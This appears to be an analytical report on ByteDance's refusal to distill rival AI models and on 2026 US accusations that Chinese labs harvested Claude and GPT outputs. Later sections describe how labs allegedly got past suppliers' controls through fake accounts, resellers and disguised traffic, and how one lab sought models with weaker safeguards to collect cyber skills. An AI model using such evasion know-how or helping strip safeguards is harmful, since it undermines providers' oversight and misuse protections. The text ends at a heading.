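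2. Also in April, the model team forbade adding GPT-generated data to the training data of ByteDance's models, and it trained engineers to follow the terms of service.
3. In September, the company carried out another internal inspection and took further measures, which included comparing samples of training data with GPT's output to stop annotators from using GPT privately.
4. In the following days, the company would conduct another full review.

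The Sunday statement is milder than Seth's account. Seth had referred to Project Seed itself, which produced Doubao's model, and to data that remained until mid-year. The Sunday statement mentions only a small experimental model and use that ended in April. Both accounts can be true if engineers used GPT's outputs in two places, but then the Sunday statement omitted the more important use.

OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with its own, which is probably why ByteDance stressed that the small model never launched. A model that nobody outside the company can use arguably doesn't compete with anything. This defense is weaker than it looks because developers often try out training methods on a small model before spending money on a large one. What the engineers learned from GPT's answers could therefore have shaped Doubao's model even if none of the text went into it.

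ByteDance also insisted that it had followed the rules. Jiang reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance* that the company said it placed great emphasis on OpenAI's terms of use. But ByteDance also told Jiang that the experimental work ended in April after it introduced a protocol to ensure compliance, which suggests that the earlier work had not complied.

On the Tuesday, ByteDance confirmed another part of Heath's report. A spokesperson told CNN that engineers still used GPT and other outside models "to a very limited extent" in evaluation and testing (He, *TikTok parent ByteDance says it's using OpenAI technology*). ByteDance gave AI Business the example of "score benchmarking". This may have meant giving GPT and Doubao's model the same test and comparing their scores, which few people would object to. But if GPT was grading the other model's answers,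 its preferences could have influenced which version ByteDance kept, even without any GPT text in the training data. Heath's source considered the evaluation work a breach of the terms, but ByteDance evidently did not.

### The April rule and the September check

All the evidence for the April rule comes from ByteDance or people close to it. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reported on 18 December that ByteDance said it had put safeguards in place in April, so the claim predates Zhang's speech by two and a half years. But the company's first known public statement of that date came after The Verge had exposed its use of GPT. No outlet has published the April instruction, and the only order Heath reported from the documents came months later.

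The rule covered only GPT's outputs, and ByteDance cited OpenAI's terms of service as the reason for it. ByteDance had a practical reason to respect those terms, because its products outside China depended on GPT. In April 2023, GPT was the obvious model to copy, so the ban may have covered most of the distillation anyone at ByteDance had in mind. Even so, ByteDance could have adopted the rule to keep a supplier happy, without believing that distillation is bad for research.

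ByteDance said little about how the September check worked. A reviewer could take a batch of questions that annotators had answered, put the same questions to GPT and measure how similar the two sets of answers were. If one annotator's answers kept coming out almost identical to GPT's, that person had probably been pasting them in. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all the answers came from GPT, and the comparison recognizes a fraction $d$ of those. The chance that a random sample of $n$ answers turns up at least one is

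$$1-(1-fd)^n$$

If 1% of the answers came from GPT and the test recognizes half of them, a sample of 500 has about a 92% chance of including at least one that the test recognizes. If only 0.1% came from GPT, the chance falls to about 22%. Annotators who reword GPT's answers make them harder to recognize, and some answers that annotators wrote themselves to simple questions will resemble GPT's. Sampling can catch careless annotators and deter others, but it doesn't remove pasted answers outside the sample. ByteDance did not publish its sample size, similarity threshold or results.

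According to Pekingnology's summary of Luo's 2026 account, the company instead sampled outputs from its models and compared them with GPT's responses. That test might show that a model had picked up traits from GPT, but it could not identify the annotator responsible. The version in ByteDance's own statement is more plausible, since the company said in 2023 that it wanted to stop annotators from using GPT.

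### Fitting the dates together

The table sets the claims about 2023 side by side.

| Date in 2023 | Reported event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Engineers use GPT in research on a small model | ByteDance's statement, in Machine Heart |
| Early in Project Seed | ByteDance uses GPT-generated data for annotation | ByteDance's spokesperson, in Heath |
| April | ByteDance checks API use and bars GPT data from training | ByteDance's statement |
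| Around mid-year | ByteDance removes GPT-generated data from its training data | ByteDance's spokesperson |
| Around August | ByteDance orders the team to stop using GPT text at any stage | Internal documents, in Heath |
| September | ByteDance compares training data with GPT's output | ByteDance's statement |
| December | ByteDance still uses GPT for evaluation | Heath's source, later confirmed by ByteDance |

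Bloomberg's *TikTok-Owner Tests ChatGPT-Style Bot After Joining China AI Race* (2023) reported in June that ByteDance was testing a chatbot called Grace on its employees, and that a pop-up message described it as based on several large language models. This is suggestive but proves little, because Bloomberg did not report whose models they were. Even if GPT was one of them, letting staff chat with it would not have broken a rule about training data.

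The dates are compatible with ByteDance having tightened its rules in steps. It could have barred new GPT data in April, finished removing the old data by mid-year, extended the ban to every stage of development in August and checked its annotators in September. Everyone could then be telling the truth. Seth's "middle of this year" would refer to the removal of old data, and the April date in the Sunday statement would refer to the end of one experiment.

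But by ByteDance's account, the experimental use had ended in April and GPT data was already barred from training, so it is unclear what the August order was meant to stop. It did not end evaluation, for which ByteDance was still using GPT in December. An order to stop using GPT text makes more sense if some of the team had kept using it despite the April rule. The heavy API use that Heath reported also suggests this, though he does not date it and some of it may have been for evaluation. A company may also repeat an order without having found a breach, for example as a legal precaution before a product launch.

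Most likely, ByteDance's engineers used GPT's outputs early in 2023, the company told them to stop in April, and some of them continued until a stricter order came in the summer. Heath's documents don't show how much of Doubao's first model depended on the data. There is also no good evidence that ByteDance kept training on GPT's text after the summer, because the continued use that Heath specifically described was for evaluation.

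### How the story changed by 2026

Luo's account of 2023 follows ByteDance's Sunday statement almost point by point, from the small model and the April checks to the search for annotators who had used GPT. His sources may have remembered this independently, but they or Luo could just as easily have relied on the old statement, so the account shouldn't be counted as a second confirmation of the April rule. Pekingnology's summary also leaves out The Verge's report, OpenAI's suspension and the admission that the training data had included GPT-generated data. Someone who read only the summary would think that a few engineers ran an experiment and the company promptly stopped it.

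Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, credits the ban to Zhang personally and extends it to all rival models. The 2023 statements refer only to GPT and attribute the training-data rule to the model team, so they support neither claim. Stan also takes the early date as a sign that ByteDance adopted the policy before it had a political reason to. This is fair as far as Washington's sanction threats are concerned, but ByteDance already had a commercial reason because it depended on an American supplier's licence.

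In 2024, Fortune retold The Verge's report and wrote that ByteDance had released Doubao "reportedly using tech from ChatGPT". Readers could take this to mean that Doubao ran on OpenAI's model, but The Verge had reported that ByteDance used OpenAI's API to develop its own model.

Seth's statement suggests that Seed has not refused to distill from the beginning, even though it was very young in April 2023. This lends some support to the rival executive, quoted by Gao, who said that ByteDance distilled at first. The executive said this changed because companies as big as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can't live off other people's models forever. Gao doesn't date the change, but the same article repeats the April 2023 ban, which is compatible with the executive's account if ByteDance distilled mainly before the ban.

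In 邓 and 张's summary of his December 2026 talk, Zhu described a decision made only after discussion, so the talk does not support a refusal from the start either. If the later debates took place as Luo describes, they are further evidence that the April rule had not settled the matter, because the researchers were in effect asking the company to relax it or make an exception.

Heath's documents are the best evidence of what ByteDance's staff were doing in 2023, because people wrote them at the time for colleagues and had no reason to make the company look principled. But outsiders have seen only the few phrases he quoted, and they can't tell from an order to stop who obeyed it. Luo's sources could in principle fill gaps in the documents, such as who wanted the April rule and why, but they add almost nothing of this kind about 2023. Their account is more useful for the later debates, for which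 no leaked documents are available, but they gave it after they knew which side had won, and when ByteDance had much to gain from a policy that looked three years old.

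## The reasons ByteDance's executives give, and the TikTok explanation

Two ByteDance executives have explained the refusal to distill on the record: Liang, the chief executive, in August 2026, and Zhu, who manages post-training, in December. Both gave technical reasons. The Information's sources also gave a political reason, saying ByteDance did not want more trouble with Washington over TikTok, but Liang denied this within a day. The motive affects how long the policy is likely to last. ByteDance could drop the rule once the danger to TikTok passes if that is why it exists, but if Zhang thinks distillation makes a lab worse at research, he should keep it whatever Washington does.

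### Liang's denial

Liang spoke at the company's mid-year staff meeting on 6 August. According to 李, he said he had seen an outside report the day before claiming that ByteDance insisted on in-house development because of external pressure, and he called this a wild guess. He said the real reason was that the company wanted the team to delay gratification and lay a good technical foundation, which he considered crucial for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He also told the staff that the most important thing was not to lose their form, in the sporting sense.

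Liang was addressing employees, not reporters, so the statement is only loosely on the record. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) attributes its account to people familiar with the meeting. But 李 and 吕 give the denial in nearly the same words, so they probably had a transcript or a summary from the company.

Liang's denial was narrower than it seems. The Information, in the passage Pekingnology quotes, had called TikTok "one reason" for the decision. Liang rejected the idea that ByteDance was developing its own models only because of outside pressure. He could say that truthfully even if pressure had played a small part. He was also talking about in-house development in general. A company can pre-train its own model from scratch and still train it on a rival's answers later, as Seed's researchers had proposed.

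In the published accounts, he didn't explain why distillation would weaken a technical foundation. The omission matters because at the same meeting he said he hoped Doubao would become one of the company's "trunk" businesses. He was asking staff to accept weaker language models in a product he wanted the company to depend on.

### Zhu's case against distillation

Zhu gave a fuller explanation on 3 December at the award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarship for young researchers, which the company has run since 2021. 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026) places the ceremony in Beijing. 邓 and 张, who published a summary the same day, describe the talk as the first systematic public account by Seed's management of its technical thinking and plans. Seed later posted the text on its official account, and 王 reprinted it from there. ByteDance would like to hire people like the scholarship's winners, so Zhu had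 a reason to present Seed as a place for original work.

He expects distillation to yield less over time. He said future models' reasoning traces will be harder to read because more of the thinking may take place in "latent space", the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally and never turns into words. The traces a competitor could still collect would be rather odd and less useful as training data.

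Seed has also worked on this kind of model. Ouro, the small model it released in 2025, runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so it can reason longer without more parameters or words. A model that reasons in words loses information whenever it picks a word, so later that year Seed developed Recycler, which reuses the internal state behind each token. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's. If other leading models use similar architectures, outsiders who see only the text will miss much of the reasoning.

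Even if traces are going to get worse, a lab can still use the good ones available today, and the expected decline could be a reason to hurry. Zhu's prediction counts against distillation only if a lab that relies on other people's traces neglects its own methods and has no alternative when good traces run out. The prediction also applies less to records of tool use, which should stay legible because a model that edits files or runs programs has to issue its commands in a form that other software can read, however it thinks in between. And a developer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can inspect the model's internal numbers as well as its text, although a student model with a different architecture couldn't simply copy those numbers.

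Zhu put more weight on the damage to feedback inside the lab. He said that if Seed added several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, the model would soon improve a great deal, but the team could no longer tell how good its pre-training had been.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $P$ be the score that Seed's model would reach without distilled data and $R$ the score of the rival's model. Suppose distillation closes a fraction $k$ of the gap between them. The final score is then

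$$S = P + k(R-P) = (1-k)P + kR$$

so any difference between two versions of pre-training shrinks by the factor $1-k$. Say the old pre-training method leads to a score of 50 and a new one to 55, the rival scores 80, and distillation closes 80% of the gap. The two versions end up at 74 and 75. A real improvement of five points now looks like one point, which is easy to mistake for chance. Since random error falls with the square root of the number of test questions, Seed would need about 25 times as many questions to see the improvement as clearly as before.

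A careful lab could get around this by post-training each version twice, with and without the rival's data, and comparing the versions trained without it. It could also look at the pre-training loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next token, which nothing added in post-training can affect. Zhu said the loss of Seed's internal models had fallen quickly this year, so Seed has at least one measure that distillation would not distort.

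Neither remedy is complete. A lower loss does not always lead to better reasoning or coding, and a second round of post-training takes chips that Seed says it lacks. Zhang Chi recalled that Seed judged its team leaders by test scores, so a leader whose scores had just jumped would also have little reason to use scarce chips to find out that the pre-training was mediocre. Zhu's objection is therefore more convincing as a claim about how people in a hurried lab behave than about what they can measure. The only exemption from performance reviews in 邓 and 张's summary is the old one for Seed Edge, which doesn't help the teams under the most pressure to raise scores.

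Zhu's remaining objection is that the team doesn't learn how the data was made. In 邓 and 张's version, a few trillion distilled tokens raise a model's abilities quickly, but a team that doesn't know how they were constructed loses the chance to explore and can't build up its own experience or methods. The published text is vaguer, saying only that a team without a coherent and complete method would find it hard to produce original results.

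When a lab distills a rival model's solutions to programming problems, its developers see the finished code and perhaps the reasoning. They don't see which problems the rival trained on, how it rewarded good attempts or which training runs failed. They will need that knowledge to build a model that solves problems no existing model can, because they will have no model to copy. This lends some support to Zhang's reported remark that a lab can get closer to Claude by distilling it but will struggle to overtake it.

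Still, Zhu overstates the loss if he means that a distilling team learns nothing, because the team has to choose the prompts, check the answers and work out which examples help. Seed also buys data from outside suppliers, and unless they explain their methods, Seed won't know how that data was made either.

Zhu also gave an example that is awkward for his argument when he said that DeepSeek had built a variant of Seed's Hyper-Connections, a way of passing more information between a model's layers, and used it in DeepSeek V4. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude. If the accusation is true, a lab can distill and still do original work on architecture. If it is false, DeepSeek became a leading Chinese lab without distilling, and Seed's refusal to distill is a poor excuse for being behind. Zhu discussed distillation only briefly and gave no measurements to help show how large any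 of these effects are.

According to 邓 and 张, Zhu admitted that ByteDance was not fully confident of becoming a world leader, and that if it fell behind or failed to lead, in-house development could leave it in a "very passive" position, with others setting the terms, or do it serious harm. He could have left this out if he only wanted to advertise the company's principles. But the admission also suited the speech, because a decision shows courage only if it carries some risk, and Zhu said he hoped ByteDance would be a company with belief and courage.

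### What Seed plans to do instead

Zhu's alternative starts with giving the base model for Seed's next generation many more parameters, which he said would help it pick up rare but valuable signals in its training data. He thinks small models may do well on everyday tasks but are more limited on unusual ones. To save resources for this, ByteDance has not bought stakes in any other company that builds general-purpose models.

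A larger model is worth training only with much more good data. Seed is building its own systems to collect and filter data, and it buys more from suppliers, which Zhu says complies with the rules. He hopes this work will teach the team how to construct and select data, experience he thinks the team would not get from distillation.

There are two versions of Zhu's estimate of the computing resources needed to make synthetic data. 邓 and 张 report him saying that 100 trillion synthetic tokens might take 1,000 trillion tokens' worth of inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one). In the published text, 1,000 trillion is the total output. The two versions mean much the same thing, because a model produces its output through inference.

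The arithmetic is daunting at first. A model with $N$ active parameters needs roughly $2N$ calculations to write a token and $6N$ to train on one. Suppose a lab pre-trains on 200 trillion tokens, half of them synthetic, and writes the synthetic half with a model of the same size. The ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{2N \times 1{,}000}{6N \times 200} \approx 1.7$$

so writing the data takes about 1.7 times as many calculations as the whole of pre-training, even before anyone checks it.

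ByteDance should be able to produce that volume, though. itnews' *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Denies IPO Plans, Unveils Doubao 2.1* put the use of Doubao models at 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. At that rate, 1,000 trillion tokens is less than six days' traffic. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the usage figures probably include text that customers send in, which takes less compute to process, and because much of the traffic may go to small models. The harder requirement is the one Zhu added to his estimate, that the reasoning in the data must be dense and of high quality. Seed's own models have to write it, and they are weaker than the rivals' models that some of its researchers wanted to use.

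ByteDance isn't avoiding distillation to save money. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, three trillion tokens of distilled data from a rival's model would cost $30 million. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report that ByteDance's managers were considering $70 billion in capital spending for the year.

Zhu also said that Seed must use its chips more efficiently. In 2023 it built a training system called MegaScale that used more than 55% of the chips' theoretical computing power, at least 1.3 times as much as the main open-source system of the time. Hyper-Connections let one type of model reach a given level of training 1.8 times as fast. If the two gains multiplied fully, which is optimistic, Seed would get about 2.3 times as much from each chip. Rivals can catch up, though, because Seed publishes much of this work. DeepSeek built on Hyper-Connections, and Seed's VeRL is now one of the most widely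 used open-source tools for reinforcement learning.

Zhu looks to Chinese suppliers for more chips. Seed pre-trained the Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and intends to train larger models on the next generation of those chips. But Seed-OSS-36B was mid-sized, so it doesn't prove that the chips can train a model many times larger.

The last part of the plan is for models to learn from the real world, through scientific experiments and robots as well as text. According to 邓 and 张, Seed may soon publish work in which a general-purpose model ran specialist software to design proteins, and an outside laboratory confirmed some of the results. This part of the plan fits the refusal to distill best, because distillation can't supply answers that no rival has found.

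Zhu attributed Seed's present position to factors other than the refusal. He said that by the second half of 2024 the leading American labs had already bet on giving models more computing time to think before they answer, and that coding then advanced faster than ByteDance had expected. He also said those labs had more valuable user data and greater investment. Employees had told The Information that people at ByteDance saw the refusal to distill as one reason for the lag. Both explanations can be right, but Zhu's suggests that Seed would have been behind anyway.

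### The TikTok explanation

The Information attributed the political motive to "people close to the company", who pointed to ByteDance's complicated history with the US government over TikTok. Drecksler instead credits the claim to the two employees who were at the meeting, and adds that training on American models' outputs would invite new scrutiny from Washington. Pekingnology's version is safer because it quotes The Information's sentence directly. People close to a company may be investors or advisers, and the quotation doesn't imply that they heard Zhang mention TikTok. In 杨's summary, Zhang left his longer-term goals undefined, so the TikTok motive may be other people's interpretation of his silence.

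Retellings strengthened both the TikTok explanation and the opposite claim. Sunil still wrote that the US relationship "partly" influenced the decision, but Hess's headline, *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (2026), mentions no other motive. Luo's sources said that TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight, but Pekingnology's headline described the ban as "unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern".

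TikTok's history in the United States gives ByteDance good reason to be careful. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, arguing that the Chinese government could use the app to gather data on Americans, but the sale never happened. Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump, by then back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 ByteDance handed TikTok's US data and security operations to a joint venture in which it kept a minority stake. Drecksler notes that ByteDance still runs TikTok's commercial business worldwide.

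Hu points out that none of the other Chinese companies in the distillation dispute has an overseas business on TikTok's scale. ByteDance therefore had more to lose in America than Moonshot or DeepSeek when US officials began in July to threaten Chinese AI developers with sanctions over distillation. Someone in its management had probably thought of this.

### Weighing the two motives

Semafor, relaying Pekingnology, and Stan both base their arguments on timing, since the April 2023 rule came long before Washington's sanction threats. But TikTok was already in trouble by then. Its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, faced a hostile hearing in Congress in March 2023, weeks before the rule. No source connects the two events, and OpenAI's terms of service are enough to explain a rule about GPT. Still, ByteDance could not ignore American opinion even before 2026. The April rule was also much narrower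 than the one Zhang laid down, so its date does little to explain why he extended it.

The ban on open-weight models is better evidence. Hu argues that a rule meant to protect TikTok would not need to cover Kimi K3, which ByteDance could run on its own servers. Zhu's technical reasons apply much more naturally to open models, as the table shows.

| Zhu's reason | Rival's closed model | Rival's open-weight model | ByteDance's own model |
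|---|---|---|---|
| Readable traces will become scarcer | Applies | Applies only if open models also do more of their thinking in latent space | Hardly applies, since Seed can inspect the model |
| Distilled data hides the quality of pre-training | Applies | Applies | Applies if the teacher is much stronger than the student |
| The team doesn't learn how to make the data | Applies | Applies, unless the maker publishes its methods | Doesn't apply |

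The rule that Luo describes bars distilling both kinds of rival model and allows self-distillation, which is roughly what follows from the lower two rows. However, Zhu gave these reasons almost four months after the rule became public, so he could have chosen them to fit it. This is less likely because The Paper had already reported in August, without explanation, that distillation interferes with long-term breakthroughs.

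ByteDance may also have had a political reason for banning K3, though this is an inference and no source reports that anyone at the company held this view. Officials who believed the White House's accusation against Moonshot could have treated a model distilled from K3 as an indirect copy of Claude. Seed's model might have picked up habits of phrasing that K3 shared with Claude, and ByteDance would have found it hard to prove that it had never sent Claude a request. By LatePost's dating, Zhang spoke about a day after the accusation, when distilling K3 was especially risky. A political motive explains a ban on every open-weight model less well than Zhu's reasons do, because nobody had made a comparable charge against most of those models.

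A total ban is also easier to enforce and defend than a partial one. If Seed were allowed to distill open models, a reviewer who found suspicious reasoning traces would have to determine which model wrote them. This would be a reason for a total ban whether ByteDance cared most about research or about Washington.

Liang's denial is weak evidence, because he had reason to make it whether or not it was true. Admitting to American pressure would have embarrassed the company in China, told Seed's researchers that they were falling behind for the sake of a video app, and shown Washington that its threats worked. Hu leaves readers to decide how much to discount the company's word. Luo's sources also deserve some caution, since their account favors the side that won the argument, though "almost zero" is a slightly weaker denial than Liang's.

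ByteDance's silence is weak evidence against the TikTok explanation. A company that wanted to impress American officials would probably have announced the policy in English as soon as the threats began. Instead, outsiders learned of it from a leak, and the first detailed explanation came in a speech in Chinese to scholarship winners. But ByteDance didn't need publicity if it only wanted to stay off the list of accused companies, since not distilling American models would have been enough.

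The technical motive was probably the main one, chiefly because the ban covers open-weight models and allows self-distillation. The risk to TikTok may have made the decision easier, which is consistent with The Information calling it "one reason". If Washington dropped its threats while Seed was still behind, ByteDance would have little political reason to keep its researchers away from open-weight models, but Zhu's objections would be just as strong.

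## US accusations of distillation and the sanction threats

In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distillation in a complaint to Congress. By September Anthropic and three US security agencies had between them accused eight Chinese developers, not including ByteDance. The accusers have good evidence of who used the US models, but their evidence of what the Chinese labs did with the answers is weaker, and outsiders have seen little of it.

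### The charges from February to September

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defenses, according to Taipei Times (2026), which based its story on Bloomberg's. In passages that The News took from Reuters, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had developed code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. Yusuf Mahmood noted in written testimony for a hearing of the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

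Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad, so the labs allegedly used resellers that ran accounts in bulk under false identities.

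MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot were mainly interested in coding and tool use. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning, and to write versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

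In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to a news report of the letter carried by Euronext, operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, used nearly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, and their exchanges with Claude numbered over 28.8 million. Anthropic addressed the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, shortly before a hearing on AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that White House officials also received it, and that the operators concentrated on software engineering and on multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself.

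The fullest set of charges came in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese labs. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, 23 million to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The period for the Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

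Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of these requests contained confidential material from companies and state bodies, whose staff could not have known it was going to an American supplier.

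Z.ai, the international name of the Chinese lab Zhipu, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days of June and July. It used most of the traffic Anthropic describes to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi, the electronics maker, reran its own users' conversations through Claude in about 400,000 exchanges. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect training data, though reselling access could also be a business in itself.

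The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI had published their own list on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development, not just a supplement, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

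| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Employees disguised their access and collected outputs automatically |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges |
| 22 July | White House | Moonshot | Training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 |
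| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024 |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | About 190 million exchanges by the five labs with published counts |

### What account and traffic logs can show

A supplier can see every request its customers send, along with the account, payment method and network address behind it. Anthropic said in February that it had used such data, and in some cases information from other companies, to attribute each campaign to a lab with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Private experimenting by an employee might explain one account, but it is a poor explanation for thousands of accounts with the same payment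 methods and synchronized traffic.

The pattern of requests is also evidence of their purpose. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so few of the accounts would have looked strange by themselves. It is much stranger for thousands of accounts to send variations of the same prompt. MiniMax gave a particularly clear sign of its purpose when it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it during the campaign.

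The counts are less certain than the attributions. Anthropic said in February that resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and in September it reported that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to decide which lab each request belongs to, and it has not published an error range. Its counts also exclude any distillation it didn't detect, so the true totals could be higher or lower.

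A supplier can't tell from ordinary logs whether a lab trained on a model's replies, used them to evaluate another model, or threw them away. Yet Anthropic wrote without qualification that Alibaba had used the transcripts to distill Claude's abilities into three generations of Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7.

Anthropic may have had better evidence than account records, because several labs also used Claude for programming. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used Claude to help build the infrastructure for developing models. These conversations could include the code that loads the collected data and the name of the model being trained. If Anthropic has such code, it has strong evidence that the labs trained on Claude's outputs, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description of what the code contains.

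Even that would not show how much the outputs improved the finished model. Only the lab could measure this, by training the same model without the outputs and comparing the two. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development depends on the size of that improvement, so access records cannot establish it.

The agencies also got dates wrong in their advisory. They claim that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates of V3, but not for the R1 release that alarmed Washington in January 2025. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's other claims about which models were distilled to train which.

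### How much text the exchanges contain

Tens of millions of exchanges sounds like an enormous amount of training data. To compare it with what a large model trains on, one has to convert it to tokens. If a lab collects $E$ exchanges and keeps $t$ tokens of Claude's writing from each, it has

$$D = E \times t$$

tokens of distilled text. None of the accusers has published an average for $t$. A short answer may take 500 tokens, an answer with some reasoning 2,000, and a long programming task 10,000 or more. The table uses all three figures.

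| Exchanges | At 500 tokens each | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February count (150,000) | 0.08 billion | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| All three labs, February (16 million) | 8 billion | 32 billion | 160 billion |
| Alibaba, June letter (28.8 million) | 14 billion | 58 billion | 288 billion |
| Five labs, September report (190 million) | 95 billion | 380 billion | 1,900 billion |

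By Zhu's figure, an American lab pre-trains on nearly 200 trillion tokens. Alibaba's 58 billion in the middle column is 0.03% of that, and the largest number in the table is just under 1%. A Chinese lab may well pre-train on less. If it used 20 trillion tokens, the shares would be ten times as large but still small. The agencies' estimate of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests amounts near the lower end of the table, but it is too imprecise to confirm this.

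Post-training is the fairer comparison because a lab would normally use such data there. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. To collect three trillion tokens from them, an amount in line with Zhu's example, Alibaba would have to keep an average of about 20,000 tokens per exchange. Long programming sessions could yield that many, but such a high average is unlikely. Zhu's warning therefore concerns more data than most of the alleged campaigns could have supplied.

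The exchanges can't all have become training examples. Z.ai used many of its requests to clean up existing data, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly used Claude to serve customers. But none of the counts include the transcripts that SenseTime bought.

The data still matters. In the earlier example of a hard problem, Seed's model generated 400,000 tokens of attempts for each correct solution. Getting a million such solutions from a stronger teacher would save 400 billion tokens of searching, though the solutions themselves might total only 20 billion tokens, at 20,000 each. Anthropic reported that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it gave no figures for those gains.

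The small volumes weaken another of Anthropic's arguments. In February it wrote that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting chip exports to China. But Claude runs on chips owned by Anthropic or a cloud company, and the Chinese lab needs chips only to train on the answers. The computing power needed for training rises with the number of tokens, so one pass through 58 billion tokens takes about 0.03% of what it takes to pre-train the same model on 200 trillion. Export controls would therefore hardly limit the distillation itself, though they could limit the student model's size and the reinforcement learning that follows.

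### Whether distilled models are less safe

Anthropic also objects to distillation on safety grounds. It builds safeguards into Claude against misuse such as developing biological weapons or attacking computer networks, and argued in February that an illicitly distilled copy would probably lack them. It said foreign governments could then use the copy for surveillance or cyberattacks, and that anyone could if the lab published the weights. By September Anthropic was stating without qualification that its safeguards "do not transfer". It also reported that a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance on almost every task.

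A distilled model could plausibly lack the original's safeguards. A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer who wants successful solutions will probably discard refusals along with other failures. Suppliers also run separate programs that screen requests and block some of them, and a student model can't copy those programs from Claude's answers.

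But a lab can add its own safety training after distillation, and a model that reached the same level without distillation would also lack Anthropic's safeguards. Distillation lets a lab get a powerful model sooner and more cheaply, so Anthropic's argument is mainly for slowing Chinese labs down. It gives no reason to expect a model that ByteDance trains entirely by itself to be safer than a distilled one, because that would depend on the safeguards ByteDance adds.

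The Z.ai case provides evidence for both sides. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. So a supplier's safeguards can keep some dangerous material out of the training data. Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

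The White House made a stronger claim. Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office, wrote in an April memo that distillation allows foreign developers to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International. Anthropic's explanation requires only that a lab didn't replace safeguards that failed to carry over, not that anyone deliberately removed them.

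### The dispute over Kimi K3

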